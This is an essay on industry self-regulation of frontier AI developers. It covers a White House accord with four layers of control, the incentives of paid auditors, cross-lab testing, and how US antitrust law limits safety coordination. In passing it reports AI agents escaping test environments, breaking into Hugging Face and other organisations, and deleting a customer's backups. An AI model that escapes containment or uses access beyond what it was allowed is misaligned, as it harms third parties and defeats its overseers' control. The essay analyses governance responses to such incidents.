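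Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the 27th, dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Costs don't easily explain the fall, because they can't have halved overnight.

An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that dealers had harassed colleagues who narrowed their spreads. NASD had known about the pricing habit since 1990 but hadn't investigated it properly, partly because the dealers had too much influence over NASD. The SEC censured NASD and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision. NASD moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary. The dealers' firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

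Avoiding odd eighths was a norm by the definition in the first section, because dealers followed it and objected when one of them didn't. It benefited dealers at their customers' expense, and DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty expect a self-regulator to investigate too little in that situation. NASD ignored the problem for years, even though it had a legal mandate and a government overseer.

Two academics could find the pattern because the quotes were on record, but nobody outside an AI forum could do the same with confidential incident reports. The planned authority could reduce this problem by publishing how many incidents each member reported and how many days after discovery it reported them, while keeping the technical details private. Some members would dislike even that, because a company that searches its logs carefully would appear to have the most failures.

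### Four layers of control

Huang and Zuckerberg had opposed a new regulator, but they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also signed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has one page of commitments and one page of signatures.

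The companies promise four layers of control. To see how they work, suppose an agent in a security test reaches the internet when it shouldn't.

1. The company's monitoring should detect this and raise an alert. The accord covers monitoring during both training and deployment, for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems in unintended ways.
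2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problem.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

The second layer might have helped at OpenAI, where a test continued after the alert of 27 June, because a team assigned to follow up every such alert would have had a better chance of stopping it. But none of the layers requires a company to tell its victims, competitors, government or the public about a breach. The accord focuses on preventing incidents and repairing faults, so it does little for four of the five acts of incident reporting.

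The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* says the accord contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify what auditors must test. The signatories do accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump calls the accord morally binding.

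On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

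These dates improve the accord because outsiders can ask each company in January whether it has hired an auditor. Hiring one would change a company's policy and organisation, though not yet what its engineers do when an alert goes off. The tight timetable also limits the first review. The auditor may have been in place for only a month when the committee meets, and the minimum standards are due the same day. The committee could confirm that the standards exist but would have almost no evidence about whether they work.

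The government officials in the talks came from the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Its head, Jay Clayton, once chaired the SEC, so he knows how a government agency can supervise a self-regulator. But according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the force's announced job is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. An official with that mission may be reluctant to delay an American company's model.

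According to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards. If so, the forum would take on a more demanding subject than it has handled before. It would also have to work with Nvidia and xAI, which were not members in June. It still has no known power to check what the companies do.

### Who audits the auditors?

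Each company will hire its own auditor, so an auditor who finds too much may lose a customer. The Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. The worry is reasonable, even though an established auditor would gain from such rules. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, a superficial one costs $1 million, and both produce the same reassuring letter, a company under pressure will be tempted to choose the cheaper one.

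An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid greatly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants. For a random selection of these plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited later polluted less.

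The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a monitoring system would catch an AI agent. Still, the experiment is better than most evidence on voluntary programmes, because the economists assigned plants to the new system at random, which ruled out a selection effect. The planned standards authority could copy the design if developers paid into a common fund and the authority chose the auditor. If it instead approved a list of auditors and let each company pick one, much of the problem would remain.

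Breaking the accord may also carry a legal penalty. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord's flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that break public promises. The FTC has done so with one signatory, Meta, which accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012, when it was called Facebook, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

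The Facebook case also shows how slow this route is, since the fine came seven years after the order. The FTC would also need a promise definite enough to prove false. It could easily prove that a company hadn't hired the independent auditor it claimed to have, but it would find it much harder to prove that the company's internal controls weren't "robust".

### Sharing reports and testing one another's models

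The accord's signatories keep their findings internal, whereas the Shared AI Findings Exchange would share lessons from confidential reports among companies. The draft gives the exchange no power to inspect or penalise members, so a company that reported nothing would face no publicly known consequence. The exchange has broad backing, but this is of limited use for frontier incidents as long as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta stay out.

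In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more intrusive arrangement, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test for false statements, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did.

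Tests by a rival have an advantage over tests by a paid auditor, because a rival isn't trying to keep a customer and may want to find faults. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish, which discouraged exaggeration. But each could refuse to repeat the exercise and had no power to delay the other's next release. At about the same time, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking Anthropic's terms of service, although Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

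These tests wouldn't easily have caught the failures of 2026. The rival examined a model through the same kind of connection customers use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations did so from test environments inside or arranged by the developer, which a rival never saw. To examine those environments, OpenAI's engineers would have to enter Anthropic's systems, as INPO's borrowed engineers enter a competitor's plant.

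### Principles without signatures

The ten Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in London on 4 December, require less of companies than any of the other arrangements. The companies helped draft them but haven't formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), which cites the BBC. The text has no provision for reporting or enforcement. The companies haven't quite reached the first level of change described in the first section.

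Some of the principles are fairly bold. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that developers and the companies that deploy their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, The National reports. The drafters also want international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems. Companies can easily accept such statements as long as nobody has to decide whether a particular model has crossed a red line.

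The principles could still matter if governments borrow from them. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the leaders of the G20 countries to ratify an agreement on AI in Manchester in November 2027, and a text the main developers helped write would be a convenient starting point. Inside the companies, the principles' effect depends on which employees bring them back. OpenAI sent George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs its programme for governments, and Anthropic sent a regional policy head, but neither is likely to supervise the tests from which agents have escaped.

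In a declaration launched in Paris in November, ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta didn't sign, and nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce these promises.

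The table compares the arrangements with FINRA.

| Body or text | Membership | Mandate | Decision rule | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public | Rules for brokers, inspection, discipline | Board with more public than industry members; the SEC approves most rules | Inspect, fine, suspend, expel |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; others unknown | Testing standards, incident rules, earlier promises, approval of auditors | Unknown | Unknown |
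| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Unknown for any later standards | None over signatories; the FTC might act on false promises |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Voluntary; over 100 organisations back it | Learning from AI security failures | Unknown; government agencies would only observe | Receive reports, recommend controls |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Two companies | Safety tests of released models | Both had to agree | Test with consent, publish |
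| Dumfries House Principles | No formal signatories | Broad principles for AI | Unknown | None |

The AI bodies whose authority is known fall in the lower half of the ladder set out earlier. Only the standards authority might reach the upper half, and its powers are the least clear.

### Would the leading companies write rules to suit themselves?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few large companies choosing them. Cohere later signed the Paris declaration, making the same promises as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with his objection because that process was open to Cohere.

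Large companies can gain from a rule even if it costs them money. Suppose every frontier model needed tests and audits costing $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on each model, while one with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. The small company might leave the market, and the large one could win its customers.

The founders' plan to assess only the most capable models would spare most small developers at first, which weakens the cartel charge. But the leading companies' own body would set the capability threshold, so developers of open models could find that their next release needs an assessment under standards they had no part in writing. They have particular reason to worry about rules that assume a developer can withdraw a model, since nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. That also means no company can stop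 a copied model from doing harm, so a strict rule for open models isn't proof of a cartel.

One good argument for industry standards is that the companies understand their systems better than officials do. The National Law Review also warns that detailed legal requirements could soon be out of date. Zuckerberg praised the accord as a significant step because every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audit. Supporters can also point out that Washington had just failed to create a regulator, so the realistic alternative for American developers in 2026 was often no common standard.

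Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up new bodies without solving the problem. That criticism has some force because many of the tasks overlap. The planned authority, the accord's signatories and the findings exchange could all have standards for the same incident, and the Frontier Model Forum already has a sharing agreement. A developer could then choose the loosest deadline and truthfully claim to follow an industry standard.

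The founders could answer part of the cartel charge by giving votes to smaller developers and to people from outside the industry, as FINRA does on its board. Adopting a rule that hurt them would be more persuasive. For example, a requirement to notify victims within four business days of discovering a breach would have put OpenAI in violation over Medicare. If OpenAI voted for such a rule and accepted a penalty the next time it was late, it would be hard to argue that it had written the rule for its own benefit.

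## How much safety coordination does competition law allow?

If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to follow a common safety rule, competition law treats this as an agreement among competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids such agreements when they unreasonably restrain trade. Companies compete on quality and how soon they release products, as well as on price, so developers who agree to wait for one another have stopped competing on speed. Customers who lose money because of an unlawful agreement can sue for three times their loss.

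American courts condemn price-fixing and a few similar practices without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show real harm to competition and lets the companies argue that the agreement also benefits customers.

### Five acts, from safest to riskiest

If developers want to stop AI agents from escaping test environments, they could cooperate in any of the ways below. The risk grades are a judgement, because courts decide each case on its facts.

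| Act | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Members describe how their agents got out | Low |
| Agreeing a testing method | All run the same escape test, and each decides what to do about its result | Low, if the test is fair |
| Requiring certification | Members release only models that pass | Moderate: the test may shut out a rival |
| Delaying releases together | Nobody releases a new model before June | High |
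| Refusing to deal | Members that rent out computers cut off a developer without a certificate | High |

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws a similar line, comparing reports of incidents and weaknesses to the sharing of cybersecurity warnings but placing discussions of release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation closer to what the law forbids. A company may slow down on its own for safety, but it takes on legal risk if it agrees with rivals that they will all do so.

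Even sharing threat data can attract antitrust regulators' attention. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sharing information about Chinese copying, but said the department monitors such collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Certification and joint delay can look alike, since both may keep a model off the market. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, thinks members of a properly run standards body may agree not to deploy a product that it has identified as unsafe. But he expects courts to reject a bare agreement to restrain innovation, unless the threat is powerful enough to change judges' minds. He argues that competitors would choose the most profitable pace, which would probably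 be much slower than the best pace for everyone else. A rule that each model waits until it passes a test is therefore legally safer than a rule that every model waits until June. With a test, a developer that fixes its model faster can still release it sooner.

*Radiant Burners* (1961) is a close precedent for refusals to deal. A manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that gas companies then wouldn't supply gas to people who used it. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. Hovenkamp says courts have since become much more tolerant of genuine safety standards. In *Eliason*, an appeals court upheld a private body's standards for commercial refrigerators and said a challenger had to show discrimination or plainly unreasonable conduct. But a forum that tells suppliers to cut off a rival goes well beyond publishing a standard.

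### Why safety is not a complete defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an association can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

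Developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert on a panel says the 1978 case arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Other panelists think the ordinary rule of reason can handle legitimate cooperation.

The case is a weaker argument against a common safety test than against a joint slowdown. A published test gives customers information, which the engineers kept from their clients, and lets developers compete on the results. A costly safeguard that mainly benefits others, like the control in the six-firm example, is harder to defend. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the victim may not be a customer of any developer. The legal defence is therefore probably weakest for the measures that firms most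 need a forum to agree on.

### How a standards body gets into trouble

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel, a small company, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for the part of the code covering such devices. He helped draft a question about delays, and the committee's chairman drafted the reply. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The competitor's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

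In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Its officers had appeared to speak with its authority, and the Court wanted to give such bodies a reason to supervise their officers. The Frontier Model Forum faces a similar risk because each voting member appoints a director. If a director used the forum's name to call a rival's model unsafe, the forum might have to pay damages.

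In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, where the plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the producers had got around its rules without breaking them. The producers argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which competition law permits, because many states and cities adopted the code. The Court rejected this argument because people with a financial interest in the result had cast votes in a private body.

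The planned standards authority would have to choose the benchmarks that decide which models need assessment. If its founders set a threshold to cover a competitor's open model, regardless of how dangerous the model was, they would be in much the same position as the steel producers. A threshold based on published evidence of danger would be easier to defend, even if it affected the same model.

### Carmakers that agreed not to be cleaner

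Competitors can also use technical meetings to keep a safety norm low. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and using more of it removes more. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the size of AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had colluded not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. It did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the arrangement.

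The Commission told the carmakers that they could lawfully coordinate on some of the things they had discussed, such as standardising the opening through which drivers add the fluid. A common opening makes refilling easier for drivers, whereas the agreement on tanks removed a reason to build cleaner cars.

The US government made a similar accusation in 1969, when it sued the leading American carmakers and their association for agreeing not to compete over pollution controls. Hovenkamp cites the case in arguing against bare agreements to restrain innovation. The carmakers settled, however, so the case is limited evidence of how a court would rule.

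The legality of an AI forum's rule often depends on whether it sets a minimum or a maximum for safety. A rule that members must report incidents within 15 days leaves each of them free to report sooner. If members agreed not to report before the fifteenth day, so that no firm looked slow, they would be doing what the carmakers did.

### What protection do companies already have?

Companies have the strongest antitrust protection when they share cybersecurity warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of cyber threats, or defences against them, for cybersecurity purposes. But the act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. If it does, companies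 will still have the 2014 statement, but that only describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law and doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

The exemption also covers only part of what AI developers want to share. It probably covers a report on how an agent stole a password, but probably not a report that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, because that threat isn't to a computer system.

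Standards bodies have a different protection, which Congress added to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 2004. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the two agencies within 90 days of starting the work owes only actual damages if it later loses a case. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. An authority controlled by three founders might not meet those conditions. The protection also doesn't cover the companies that take part.

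If a court found that a joint six-month delay had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each, the loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $360 million. The act could reduce a qualifying body's liability to $120 million for its standards work, but its members would still face the full amount. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the existing protections as only partial and suggests involving the government.

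Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They have needed these letters more since December 2024, when the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 but hadn't issued one by the summer. One proposal would give research collaborations a safe zone up to a market share of 25 per cent, which the leading developers together would almost certainly exceed.

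### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay on slowing down, Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. These positions are compatible if the talks covered tests and threats, while Amodei was also considering the pace of development. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown.

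FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers against new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, were also sceptical. Khan thought existing law was sufficient, and Kanter said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because it was already legal.

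Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, was more open. He said the department was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI, and that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. As of 17 September none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This suggests fear of the law wasn't the main obstacle to cooperation, or at least that companies hadn't tried hard to remove it. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

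Companies that ask for permission to coordinate risk having the request used against them in court. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI), alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

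The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and companies can make similar announcements for their own reasons. But the suit could discourage public pledges that rivals then match, as OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators. That promise is easier to defend than a slowdown, because letting in an evaluator doesn't by itself delay a product.

Congress has considered a narrower exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured such an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Negotiations on the bill were continuing on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*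 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so the exemption was not yet law. It would fill the gap on biological threats but, as described, wouldn't protect an agreement on release dates.

Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts favoured guidance over an exemption. The Justice Department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes advice about companies' internal controls, not about cooperation between rivals. Prosecutors may give companies credit for detecting and reporting their own problems, which gives developers some reason to search their logs.

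### Designing a forum that lawyers can accept

A forum can lower its members' legal risk by limiting what they discuss and who sees it. Mondaq recommends a narrow, written definition of the project. A definition such as "improving AI safety" is too broad because it could include a conversation about whether to postpone a launch. A narrower definition, such as "finding out how agents escape from test environments", gives the chair a reason to stop that conversation.

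An antitrust lawyer should approve the agenda, attend the meetings and check the minutes. Having a lawyer in the room may make engineers more guarded, which would weaken a forum that depends on persuasion. Lawyers could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a form for incident reports. For example, an engineer whose company lost a customer's backups could then describe the AI agent's steps and the permission setting that failed, and leave out the customer's name, the contract price and the next model's release date.

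A forum should publish membership criteria that relate to its work, give reasons for each refusal, and allow appeals to someone who doesn't work for a competitor. It can keep its technical group small if it gives other developers the group's warnings and a fair chance to pass any test. Limiting how many votes new members can cast would make it harder to pack a meeting, as the steel producers did.

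Some safety work requires access to commercial secrets. To schedule tests before release, for example, somebody has to know when each model will be ready. Outside staff could collect those dates under a confidentiality agreement, book the testers and tell each developer only its own slot. The staff should publish combined figures only when enough firms have contributed, because in a forum of three, a firm that knows its own figure can use the average to work out the total for the other two.

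Each developer should also decide for itself how to respond to a warning, and record its reasons. If three companies postpone their launches after the same warning, those records would help show that each had decided independently.
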